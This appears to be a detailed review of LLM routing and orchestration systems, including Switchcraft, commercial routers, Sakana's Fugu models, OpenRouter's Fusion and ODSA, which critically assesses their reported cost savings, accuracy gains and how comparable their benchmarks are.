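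Some evidence also suggests that better methods could still help. In tests by Lu and colleagues, more data and fine-tuning together added 1.19 points, while their separate gains sum to 0.89, and there is no evidence that the gains would stop there. The fine-tuned routers also ranked the models slightly better, at 68.0%. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, Avengers-Pro scored 57.6%, while the best single model scored 54.5%. To do this, it must have found differences between questions within the benchmark, as well as recognising which benchmark they came from.

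Similar results from different methods could also reflect a shared weakness. Most of the routers in the main comparison used frozen encoders trained to represent meaning, which may not be what determines which model succeeds. Two math problems can be about the same subject and look alike, but one may need a much longer calculation. Fine-tuning the encoders can partly correct this, but Lu and colleagues tried it only with encoders of up to about 340 million parameters, which may be too small to judge how difficult a problem is for a much larger model.

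On balance, the evidence suggests that short exam-style questions contain only weak clues about which model will answer correctly. There is much less evidence about longer work. Of the 5,000 test questions in Nine-by-30k, 3,387 were reading comprehension or similar questions, and only 16 involved coding. A long bug report may contain more clues about which model would suit it, but researchers would need far more coding tasks to test this.

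Lu and colleagues propose having several models each start an answer. The router could then use these partial answers, or the models' confidence in them, along with the problem to decide which model should continue. The first few lines of an answer might show that a model has misread the problem, even if nothing in the problem suggested that the model would misread it.

The paper does not test this proposal, which would also cost more. If nine models each wrote the first tenth of an answer, they would generate almost a full answer's worth of text before the router chose a model, and all nine would have to read the problem. The router's accuracy would still be at most 1 − β, as a cascade's is.

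Reading an answer helps a router only if it can predict whether the answer will be correct. FrugalGPT judged a complete answer from Qwen3-235B before deciding whether to call GPT-5, but it was still 6.3 points less accurate than GPT-5 alone. Accuracy also fell when Shihab and colleagues tried to pick the most confident of four models. Neither result rules out a better use of partial answers, especially since FrugalGPT was designed to save money, but a router would need to learn which early signs predict failure.

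## Commercial routers: cost and accuracy

Businesses mostly buy routers to save money. In *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, Mills (2026) attributes the boom in routing to worries about AI costs and reports that the payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion. In companies' own tests, routers cost much less than the best single model, but most are about as accurate or somewhat less accurate. The best evidence of a gain in accuracy comes from Microsoft's Switchcraft, but at a setting that saves almost no money.

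*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) presents a router for tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. Cloudflare announced a general-purpose router in *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026), and InfoQ reported the router's benchmark results in *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026). LiteLLM and TrueFoundry make software that passes a customer's requests to many models. Both have tested their own routers, TrueFoundry in *How we cut LLM cost by two-thirds without losing quality*. Chaos Labs tested its router on two pools of models, in *Task-level routing across the GPT-5.6 model family* (2026) and *Task-level routing across Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (2026).

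| Router | Pool | Training labels or method | Test | Accuracy: router / best single model | Cost against best single model | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchcraft | Six GPT models, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen-3.5-9B | Whether each model's tool call matched the correct one | 12,282 tool-use queries | 82.9% / 82.3% (GPT-5.3-chat) | 84% less | Agarwal and colleagues, Microsoft |
| Applied Compute | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Which model fixed the bug most often, with ties going to the cheapest | Held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks | About 76% / 83.4% (Opus 4.7) | About 25% less than GPT-5.5, which costs roughly as much as Opus | Becker and Garg, Applied Compute |
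| Cloudflare Auto Router | – | Classifier rates complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context | Cloudflare's benchmark | 10 points below Claude Opus 5.5 | About 67% less | Cloudflare, as reported by InfoQ |
| LiteLLM, coding agent | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | GPT-5.4-mini rates difficulty | 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 76.2% / 76.2% (Opus 5) | 27% less | LiteLLM |
| LiteLLM, single prompts | Claude Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | – | 220 prompts from six benchmarks | 91.8% / 94.5% (Opus 5) | 40% less | LiteLLM |
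| TrueFoundry | One model for each of three difficulty levels | Fixed rules rate difficulty | About 4,700 calls from 16 datasets | 98% of Opus 5's score | 69% less | TrueFoundry |
| Chaos Labs, GPT pool | GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, Sol | – | 100 customer-service tasks | 66% / 65% (Sol) | 52% less | Chaos Labs |
| Chaos Labs, open pool | Qwen3.7 Plus, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | – | 99 customer-service tasks | 81% / 87% (Kimi K3) | 61% less | Chaos Labs |

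### Switchcraft's 0.6-point lead

Agarwal and colleagues ran about 122,000 queries through all eight models and compared each tool call with a known correct one. They trained a small classifier, with 66 million parameters, to predict which models would make the correct call. Switchcraft picks the cheapest model that the classifier gives at least a 50% chance of being right.

The calls were hard to grade. A widely used checker scored GPT-5.3-chat at only 35.1%, mostly because it rejected harmless differences such as the order of items in a list. The researchers' own checker scored the same outputs at 85.8%. They also tried an AI judge, but it often accepted calls with subtly wrong values.

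The lead over GPT-5.3-chat is 0.65 points before rounding. If the two systems had answered separate samples of 12,282 queries, a difference of less than about 0.9 points could easily be chance. They answered the same queries, which makes the comparison more sensitive, but the lead would be statistically significant only if one was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 13% of queries. That share can't be calculated from the published accuracies. Agarwal and colleagues describe the difference as within the variation between training runs.

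The choice of training run is a bigger problem. The researchers trained the router with 20 random seeds and reported the best one. The average across all 20 was 81.9%, slightly below GPT-5.3-chat. The headline 82.94% is probably a score on the validation set, which the researchers used to choose the seed. The same figure appears for both the validation and test sets, and the best scores of two other versions of the router also match to two decimal places. These matches are very unlikely to be chance, since the two sets contain different queries, over 12,000 in each. GPT-5.3-chat scored 83.6% on the validation set, which would put the router 0.7 points behind.

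An appendix contains better evidence for a gain. When the router picks the model with the highest predicted chance of success and considers cost only in near-ties, it averages 85.2% across the 20 seeds, which vary by only about 0.3 points. That average is 1.6 to 2.9 points above GPT-5.3-chat, depending on which of GPT-5.3-chat's two scores is the baseline, but the router costs just 3% less. A middle setting averages 83.5%, about the same as GPT-5.3-chat, and costs 73% less.

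The test queries came from the same five collections as the training queries, so these results may not carry over to other work. The router also did worse in long conversations. A later version of *Switchcraft* includes a test that executes the tool calls in simulated multi-turn tasks. The router scored 72.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% and cost 3.8 times as much.

### Applied Compute's coding router

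Becker and Garg don't say how many tasks they held out to test their router. If they held out 100, the router's score of about 76% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The scores for the single models, including Opus's 83.4%, are based on all 497 tasks.

Becker and Garg trained the router by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for choosing the winning model and 0 for choosing either of the others. In one example, the router sent a bug in the Django web framework to Opus, which fixed it, but the router got no reward because Nemotron could fix it for less. Nemotron was the winning model on about three-quarters of the tasks. When they gave half credit for a costlier model that did equally well, the router learned to send everything to Opus. Their final reward put accuracy first and used cost only to break ties. But a needlessly expensive choice earned the same zero as a choice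 that failed to fix the bug, which may help explain why the router scored so far below Opus.

The router can run read-only commands in the code repository before it chooses a model. For example, it can send a bug report about inconsistent behaviour to Opus if the affected function appears in more than two files. Becker and Garg report that this version did better than one that saw only the bug report and a fixed summary of the repository. This is some evidence that long tasks offer clues that short exam questions lack. But some obvious clues didn't help, including the length of the bug report and whether it contained an error trace.

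### What 21 tasks can show

LiteLLM's router solved 16 of 21 tasks for $14.34, and Opus 5 solved 16 for $19.74. A score of 16 out of 21 is compatible with a true success rate from 53% to 92%. If the router's true rate were ten points lower than Opus's, it would tie or win about 30% of the time in a test this small, assuming independent results. The test can rule out a very large loss of accuracy, but it can't show that the two are equally accurate.

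LiteLLM also tested five versions of the router and reported the best one's result in its headline. The five solved 16, 16, 14, 14 and 13 tasks, an average of 14.6. The other version that matched Opus saved only 6%.

The Chaos Labs result has the same weakness, since its one-point lead on 100 tasks is a difference of one task. With the open models, the company's router was six points less accurate than the best of those models.

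On LiteLLM's 220 prompts, the router got about six fewer right than Opus 5. Its error rate was 8.2%, about half again as high as Opus's 5.5%. LiteLLM describes this result as 97.1% of Opus's quality. On a larger set of 8,399 questions, the router kept 87.3% of Opus's quality and cost 74.5% less.

### Why costs fall so reliably

Many requests are easy enough for a cheap model. In Switchcraft's validation set, all eight models were right on 48% of the queries, and seven of the eight were right on another 20%. The average query costs about 23 times as much with GPT-5.3-chat as with GPT-5-nano. Everyday traffic may be easier still. TrueFoundry says most of it consists of easy requests, and LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* reports saving 51.1%, or $12,249, on 272,876 real requests over four months.

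The size of the saving also depends on the model chosen for comparison. In an earlier pool, Switchcraft scored 82.7% and cost 88% less than the best model, GPT-4.1, which scored 83.2%. But GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2% and cost 86% less than GPT-4.1. Compared with GPT-4.1-mini alone, the router cost 17% less and scored about half a point higher.

A developer can also save money without a router by sending a random share of requests to a cheaper model. A useful router should be more accurate than a random mix of the same models at the same cost. The published figures allow a rough comparison:

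| Router | Random mix | Router's accuracy | Mix's expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchcraft, average of 20 seeds | GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.3-chat | 81.9% | 79.6% |
| Applied Compute | Nemotron 3 Ultra and Opus 4.7 | About 76% | About 79% |
| LiteLLM, 21 tasks | Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | 76.2% | 66% |

Switchcraft clearly beats the random mix. LiteLLM leads it by about two tasks, which could be luck. The estimate for Applied Compute assumes that Opus and GPT-5.5 each cost exactly three times as much as Nemotron, but Becker and Garg say "roughly". The held-out tasks may also have been harder than average. Their router may therefore not be worse than a random mix, but their figures don't show that it is better.

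In *Auto Routing Benchmark*, LiteLLM compares two of its routers with random assignment of requests at matching cost. The router based on the meaning of each request did significantly better than random assignment, with 82 of 90 questions answered correctly. The router based on fixed rules about complexity got 71 right, which was not significantly better than random assignment. Both routers cut costs by about 58%.

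### What erodes the savings

In a long conversation, a model has to process the whole history with each new request. Providers store this work in a prompt cache and charge much less for text the model has already read. For Claude Opus 5.5, new input costs $4 per million tokens and cached input costs $0.20 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). A router that switches models can lose this discount, because the new model has no cache of the conversation.

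*SCX Router* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of the next request:

(r × N_c + p_in × N_n + p_out × N_o) / 1,000,000,

where N_c is the number of tokens in the history, N_n the number of new input tokens and N_o the expected number of output tokens. The prices p_in and p_out are per million tokens. The history rate, r, is the cached price if the current model continues and its cache is still usable. For any other model, r is the full input price.

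Suppose a coding session has reached 200,000 tokens, and the next request adds 1,000 tokens of input and needs 1,000 of output. Continuing with Opus 5.5 costs 6.4 cents. Switching to a model whose prices are all a quarter as high costs 20.6 cents, because that model has to read the whole history at its full input price. Its later requests cost only 1.6 cents each, so the switch pays off if the cheaper model handles at least four requests in a row.

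A model used earlier in a conversation may still have some of the history in its cache, so *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) tracks how much each model can reuse. *TurnCost* (2026) identifies three routers for agents whose cost figures leave out caching: AgentRouter, SWE-Router and MTRouter.

A router can save money even when switching models reduces cache use. LiteLLM's best router in the 21-task test changed models on 54% of turns and had a cache hit rate of 78%, compared with 89% for Opus alone, but it still cost less than Opus. The later version of *Switchcraft* compares ways of limiting switches when every model has its own cache. Keeping the current model as long as the router predicted it would be right cost 7.3% more than choosing afresh each turn, with similar accuracy. Choosing only on the first turn saved 19% but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

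Some reported savings come from both caching and routing. Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) attributes the lower cost of its AI code reviewer to both, so the 68% doesn't measure the effect of routing alone.

Long sessions also make difficulty harder to judge. In LiteLLM's example, a user asks for a plan to redesign a component and then replies "Yes, go ahead". The reply looks simple but may authorise difficult work. Lo notes in *Auto-Router* that a simple question asked 300,000 tokens into a coding session can't go to a small model, because the history won't fit. Showing the router more of the conversation can help, but it can also raise the cost. In LiteLLM's 21-task test, one router solved 14 tasks when it saw only the latest message and 16 when it saw the last three user messages, but its cost rose by 44%. Cloudflare's classifier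 factors in what is at stake in a request, but InfoQ reports that practitioners doubt whether this judgement stays reliable over a long agent session.

Cheap models may also generate more tokens. In Switchcraft's tests, Kimi-K2.5 cost $3 per million output tokens and GPT-5.3-chat cost $14. But Kimi averaged 183 output tokens per query and GPT-5.3-chat averaged 47, so Kimi's output cost only about 17% less. GPT-5-nano averaged 170 tokens, including 118 of hidden reasoning that the customer still pays for. Agarwal and colleagues therefore rank models by their actual cost on the training queries, not by their list prices.

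### Independent tests

Outside researchers have tested several commercial routers, though not the ones in the table above. OpenRouter's automatic router did worse than GPT-5 in tests by Li and colleagues. *RouterArena* (2025) covers Microsoft's Azure Model Router, the router from the company Not Diamond and GPT-5's built-in router. Wang and colleagues tested the Azure, Not Diamond and OpenRouter routers and two others. They recorded only which model each router chose, then generated and graded the answers themselves, so that differences in how the products call their models wouldn't affect the comparison.

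Customers can't predict from such tests how much a router will save on a different mix of requests. In *Model router in Foundry Models*, Microsoft advises customers to measure cost and quality on their own workloads.

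## Systems that combine several models' work

A router returns one model's answer, so it can't solve a problem that every model in its pool gets wrong. An orchestrator sometimes can, because it passes work between models or writes a new answer from several drafts. In their developers' tests, orchestrators have beaten the best single model by more than routers usually do. But they also use several times as much computation, and in one test two copies of the same model produced most of the gain.

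### How Fugu chooses a model

The Japanese company Sakana AI released two orchestrators, Fugu and Fugu-Ultra, in June 2026. Its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains how both work. The models in their pool, which Sakana calls workers, include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Fugu is a language model that picks one worker for each input. A small extra layer, the selection head, turns the model's internal state into a score for each worker. Fugu doesn't write any text to make its choice, which keeps the delay short.

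Sakana trained Fugu in two stages, starting with single questions that have known answers. Every worker answered each question several times, and Sakana averaged its results. It then turned the averages into target probabilities:

p(j) = exp(r̄ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(r̄ₖ/τ),

where r̄ⱼ is worker j's average score on the question and τ is a temperature. Suppose three workers average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and τ is 0.1. Their targets are 73%, 27% and less than 0.1%. A label that named only the winner would treat the other two workers as equally bad, and one lucky run could change it. With soft targets, Fugu learns that the top two are both reasonable choices. Training adjusts only the selection head and a small set of scaling factors inside the language model.

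Single questions don't show how well a worker edits files or reacts to a failed test. Sakana observed that some models plan well but are less reliable with tools. In the second stage, Sakana therefore trained Fugu on whole coding tasks. Fugu chose a worker at every turn and scored 1 if the task was completed and 0 if not.

A single pass or fail at the end of a long task doesn't show which choices helped, so Sakana used evolutionary search. It made many slightly altered copies of Fugu's trainable parameters, ran each copy on the tasks, and averaged the most successful copies to start the next round. Sakana found this much more stable than continuing with the first method.

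### How Fugu-Ultra writes a workflow

Fugu-Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies a worker, a subtask in ordinary language and the earlier results the worker may read. The plan might be a simple chain, or it might have two workers answer independently and a third combine their answers. The output of the last step is Fugu-Ultra's answer.

Workers can't see each other's actions within a workflow unless the plan allows it. Sakana says that without this restriction, later workers follow the first one's approach and add little. Workers can see what happened in earlier workflows in the same conversation, so they don't have to find the same files again.

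Sakana trained Fugu-Ultra by reinforcement learning. Fugu-Ultra wrote several workflows for each question, and each workflow earned 1 if its final answer was correct, 0.5 if it was valid but its answer was wrong, and 0 if it was unreadable. Training made the workflows that scored above the group's average more likely. If all of them succeeded, none was above average, so Fugu-Ultra learned only from questions where some workflows scored higher than others. The reward didn't penalize extra steps, so training didn't favor shorter workflows over longer ones that worked equally well.

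### Scores against the workers

Sakana compared both systems with three of their workers on 11 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra | Best worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 59.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 80.2 | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 92.9 | 93.2 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
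| LiveCodeBench Pro | Harder programming problems | 87.8 | 90.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 47.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Reading scientific charts | 85.1 | 86.6 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 60.1 | 58.7 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
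| τ³ Banking | Customer service | 21.7 | 20.6 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) |
| Long Context Reasoning | Questions about long documents | 74.7 | 73.3 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
| MRCRv2 | Finding details in long texts | 86.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu-Ultra beats the best worker on seven benchmarks, ties on one and loses on three. Fugu wins on seven and loses on four. Some of the leads are tiny. Fugu-Ultra's lead on Humanity's Last Exam amounts to about five of the 2,500 questions.

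The best worker varies by benchmark, so beating the best worker on each benchmark is harder than beating any one model overall. GPT-5.5 has the highest average of the three workers, at 70.5. Fugu averages 71.9 and Fugu-Ultra 74.4. A lookup table that used the best worker for each benchmark would average 72.8, above Fugu but 1.5 points below Fugu-Ultra. If the scores are comparable, recognising the type of task therefore can't explain all of Fugu-Ultra's lead.

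Fugu does much worse than Opus on SWE-Bench Pro. Its score of 59.0 is close to GPT-5.5's 58.6, which would make sense if Fugu sent most of the work to GPT-5.5, but Sakana doesn't explain the result.

### How switching escapes the limit

On a benchmark where each question gets a single answer, such as GPQA-Diamond, Fugu is an ordinary router, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. It can exceed that limit on a long task, even though it calls only one worker at a time, because it can choose a different worker for the next step after seeing each command's output or test result.

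Sakana found that Fugu switched between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on Terminal Bench. In one task, GPT-5.5 set up a code repository and tried to merge two versions of a program. When the merge failed, Fugu switched to Opus. Opus rechecked the setup, found that neither version contained the required rule, and worked out the rule.

Fugu-Ultra can also exceed the limit on a single question by combining drafts. On a Humanity's Last Exam question about the video game Heroes of Might & Magic III, it had Gemini and GPT-5.5 answer separately. Both were wrong, Gemini because it used a wrong starting value and GPT-5.5 because it misapplied a rule. Fugu-Ultra then called Gemini again with both drafts, and Gemini kept the correct part of each and reached the right answer.

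In a SWE-Bench Pro task, Opus traced a login error through the server code without finding the cause. Fugu-Ultra then had GPT-5.5 start over, and GPT-5.5 found the fault in the client program. Opus then wrote the fix.

Sakana picked these cases to illustrate successful strategies, and they don't show that using different models was necessary. A second copy of Opus, starting without the first one's assumptions, might also have looked at the client program. Gemini might have answered the game question correctly on another attempt. Sakana doesn't compare Fugu-Ultra's workflows with the same workflows run on copies of one model.

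### How comparable the scores are

Most of the scores for the workers in Sakana's table come from the workers' developers or from public leaderboards. Sakana tested Fugu and Fugu-Ultra itself, often with a different harness (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs the test).

Some of Sakana's changes to the harness could have raised its own scores. On LiveCodeBench, it changed the test program so that valid solutions wouldn't crash when they read their input in a certain way. The workers' scores came from the testing company Vals AI, and Sakana doesn't say whether Vals AI had made the same correction. For SciCode, Sakana updated three software packages because the old versions made some correct solutions fail. The workers' SciCode scores came from another company's leaderboard.

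Fugu's largest lead was 4.4 points on LiveCodeBench, although it acts as a simple router on such questions. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Sakana ran the workers itself and allowed them five retries if they timed out or ran out of tokens. Fugu scored 0.6 points less than GPT-5.5 on that benchmark, and Fugu-Ultra scored 2.4 points more. That 2.4-point lead is better evidence for combining models than Fugu-Ultra's 4.7-point lead on LiveCodeBench.

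Harness differences can also put Sakana at a disadvantage. It used a deliberately minimal harness for SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic may have used a better one to get 69.2% with Opus, which might explain part of Fugu's deficit. Fugu-Ultra scored 73.7% with the same minimal harness.

The larger problem is that Sakana doesn't report how much computation any system used on these benchmarks, in either tokens or cost. It set the workers to their maximum reasoning effort, and Fugu-Ultra can call five of them on one question. On longer tasks, there is also no limit on how many actions each worker can take. Fugu-Ultra is priced at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable*, but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it uses.

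One of Sakana's other tests, AutoResearch, used the same harness for every system. In this test, a model repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model and keeps the changes that help. Each system ran 123 experiments over about 14 hours on one graphics processor. The measure was bits per byte, which is lower when the trained model predicts text better.

Over three runs, Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 and the best single model averaged 0.9781. The difference of 0.0007 is about half its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Both had the same number of experiments and the same computation for each one, but Fugu-Ultra could use more computation to decide what to try.

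Fugu-Ultra had a clearer lead in a test on classical Japanese letters, whose characters are scattered across the page. Each model wrote a program to predict the reading order, and the same search procedure improved every program over many rounds. Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776, where 1 is perfect, the best single model's scored 0.642, and Fugu's scored 0.473. Sakana had 25 annotated pages and seems to have used them both to guide the search and to calculate the final scores, so the programs might do worse on new letters.

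### Later versions

Sakana AI released Fugu-Ultra v1.1 in July 2026. *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points over the first version. Sakana also claims that the new version beats Anthropic's Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning tasks, although Fable 5 isn't in its pool of models.

That would mean a team of models can outperform a stronger model outside the team, which is different from beating the best model in the pool. It also wouldn't show how much of the performance comes from the orchestrator and how much from its workers. Sakana upgraded the workers in v1.1, so Fugu-Ultra would probably have improved even without better planning.

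A further version, Fugu Ultra v2, followed in September. According to Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026), it has the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, without Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6-Astra in its pool. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, it scored 48.3, compared with 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Opus 5. That lead is much wider than any in the June table. Sakana also reports that on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, v2 outperformed models that cost three to five times as much per token. But a system that calls several models may use more tokens, so it may not be cheaper per task.

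### Fusion and copies of one model

OpenRouter's Fusion combines models by a fixed procedure. It sends a request to a panel of models, which search the web and answer independently. A judge model reads their answers and lists points of agreement, contradictions and gaps, along with insights that appear in only one answer. A model then writes the final answer using this analysis.

OpenRouter tested Fusion on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Each task has a checklist of about 39 weighted criteria, and an AI judge grades every answer three times. Answers get partial credit and lose points for errors. Combining drafts should help on this kind of test, as on Patel and colleagues' business cases, because one draft can supply what another left out.

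OpenRouter has published two sets of results. The scores below are from the June 2026 version, Thomas's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, in which Opus 4.8 wrote every panel's final answer.

| Panel | Panel's score | Best member alone | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 69.0% | 65.3% (Fable 5) | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% | 60.0% (GPT-5.5) | 8.3 |
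| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6% | 60.0% (GPT-5.5) | 7.6 |
| Opus 4.8 twice | 65.5% | 58.8% (Opus 4.8) | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 60.3% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 4.4 |

Fable 5's content filters blocked seven tasks, so the scores in the first row cover only the other 93 and aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

Opus scored 58.8% alone, 65.5% when combined with another run of itself and 67.6% when combined with GPT-5.5. Combining two Opus runs therefore achieved about three-quarters of the 8.8-point gain from combining Opus with GPT-5.5, without using a different model. Replacing the second Opus run with GPT-5.5 added only 2.1 points, and part of that may reflect GPT-5.5's slightly higher score on its own.

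That 2.1-point difference could also be due to chance. OpenRouter gives no margins of error. If the difference between the two panels had a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, its average over 100 tasks would have a standard error of 1.5 points.

Thomas attributes much of the benefit to the synthesis step, since two runs of the same model may find different sources and reason differently. But two runs also do more research than one. Every model had the same tools and a fixed limit on tool calls, so two Opus runs could make twice as many searches as one if each got the full limit. OpenRouter suspects that Opus would have scored higher with a larger limit, but it didn't test a single Opus run with double the limit. Its results therefore can't separate the benefit of synthesis from the benefit of more searching.

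The earlier version, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026), shows how much such comparisons depend on the scores of models working alone. In May, the panel of three cheap models scored 63.8%, with Gemini 3 Flash writing the final answer. The panel's best member scored 42.0% alone, so the panel seemed to gain 21.8 points. In June, DeepSeek's solo score was 60.3%, up from 40.6%, and Kimi's was 53.7%, up from 27.3%. The panel's score rose by less than a point, even though the stronger Opus 4.8 now wrote the final answer, and its gain over its best member shrank to 4.4 points.

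OpenRouter doesn't explain these jumps. Perhaps DeepSeek and Kimi often failed in May for technical reasons, such as trouble with the search tools, and the rest of the panel made up for it. Whatever the cause, most of the apparent advantage disappeared when the baselines improved.

Adding more models doesn't always help. In May, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 changed the score from 66.0% to 65.9%. It raised scores in academic research and product comparison but lowered them in general knowledge and several other fields. In June, adding it to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 raised the score by 0.7 points but required another full research run.

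### Different models against repeated samples

Fusion resembles a mixture-of-agents. The main alternative, Self-MoA, uses repeated samples from the best model instead of combining different models. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* by Wenzhe Li and colleagues (2025), which Josef Chen cites, found that Self-MoA often does better. The paper explains this as a trade-off between quality and diversity, since adding a different model usually means adding a weaker one.

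Weaker members do even more harm in a simple vote. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the strong one when it is right.

Chen tested all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models. On MMLU-Pro, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the average loss was 2 points.

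He then compared different models of similar quality with repeated samples from the best one. The six models he chose were only roughly equal, scoring between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 between samples from the same model. With three answers on each side, the different models did better by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

Chen repeated the calculation with 60 different ways of splitting the samples. The different models did better every time, by 1 to 5 points. But all 60 used the same models and questions, so this doesn't show that the result would hold with others. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant. Chen describes the benefit of diversity as supported in one setting but not established.

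The comparison holds the number of answers equal, unlike OpenRouter's comparison of panels with single models. It suggests that combining different models can raise scores more than extra attempts alone, but only by a few points, and only if none of the models is much weaker than the best.

### ODSA and orchestration without different models

Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, tested a system whose orchestrator and workers are all copies of one model. The orchestrator never tries to solve the problem itself. It can ask for a new attempt using a particular approach, ask a worker to compare earlier attempts and write a better one, or propose an answer as final. A verifier then checks the proposed answer for mistakes. If it finds one, it writes a correction, and the work continues.

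The verifier has no answer key and can't run code, so unlike a proof checker, it adds no outside information. Any improvement has to come from making better use of the model's own knowledge.

Meng and Zhang tested three open models on 50 problems each from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and LiveCodeBench (LCB). They compared ODSA with other methods that cost about the same using the same model. In "selection", the model chooses one of several attempts. In "aggregation", it reads them all and writes a new answer. In "revision", it repeatedly criticises and rewrites its answer. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over three runs.

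| Method | Gemma 4 31B, HLE | GPT-OSS-120B, HLE | DeepSeek V4 Flash, HLE | Gemma 4 31B, LCB | GPT-OSS-120B, LCB | DeepSeek V4 Flash, LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 42.7 | 45.3 | 62.0 | 81.3 | 86.7 | 98.7 |
| Revision | 54.0 | 44.0 | 64.0 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 95.3 |
| Majority vote | 44.7 | 49.3 | 65.3 | – | – | – |
| Selection | 37.3 | 53.3 | 74.7 | 78.7 | 88.0 | 99.3 |
| Aggregation | 60.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 98.7 |
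| ODSA | 60.7 | 50.0 | 75.3 | 95.3 | 90.0 | 99.3 |

ODSA beat a single answer in all six cases, by 0.6 to 18.0 points, at 9 to 22 times the cost. So orchestration can produce large gains even when the models are identical. However, these models are weaker than Fugu-Ultra's workers and may have had more room to improve.

Most of the gain didn't require an orchestrator. On average, ODSA scored 9.0 points higher than a single answer, and aggregation, which follows a fixed recipe, scored 7.4 points higher. Each benchmark had only 50 problems, so each problem is worth 2 points and the difference between these averages could be due to chance. The three runs used the same problems, so agreement between runs is weak evidence of how the methods would do on others.

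Extra computation doesn't always help. Repeated revision lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on LiveCodeBench from 86.7% to 73.3% while costing about eight times as much as one answer. Gemma's low score for selection on Humanity's Last Exam is partly due to formatting, because Gemma often replied in prose and the program took the first number in the reply as its choice.

ODSA always returns an answer that one of its workers wrote. On Humanity's Last Exam, when at least one worker had written a correct answer, ODSA returned a correct answer about 81% of the time. Given ODSA's overall accuracy, this implies that its workers found a correct answer to about 75% of the questions with Gemma, 62% with GPT-OSS and 92% with DeepSeek. If ODSA had always chosen a correct answer when a worker had written one, its accuracy with DeepSeek would have risen from 75.3% to about 92%.

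Meng and Zhang also removed parts of ODSA to see which ones mattered. Removing comparisons lowered accuracy by 2 points or less. Removing verification lowered it for two models and raised it for Gemma. Preventing the orchestrator from suggesting approaches raised GPT-OSS's accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 3.3. Most of these changes were smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment isn't evidence that any one part reliably produces the gain.

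### What a fair test would hold equal

These tests answer different questions because they hold different things equal.

| Test | Budget | Tools and harness | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra, 11 benchmarks | Not matched | Often different | Up to five worker steps against one model working alone |
| Fugu-Ultra, AutoResearch | Same computation per experiment, model use not matched | Same | 123 experiments each |
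| Fusion | Not matched | Same | Two or three research runs and a synthesis against one run |
| Chen, models of similar quality | Not matched | Same | Three answers on each side |
| ODSA against other methods | Similar cost | Same | Set so that costs were similar |

A fair test would give every system the same budget, tools, harness and number of attempts. The budget should cover all the tokens a system uses, including the orchestrator's plans, discarded drafts and the judge's analysis. A limit on tool calls should apply to the whole system, since a limit per model gives a larger panel more calls. Retries after a timeout should count as attempts. Corrections to a faulty test program should apply to every system.

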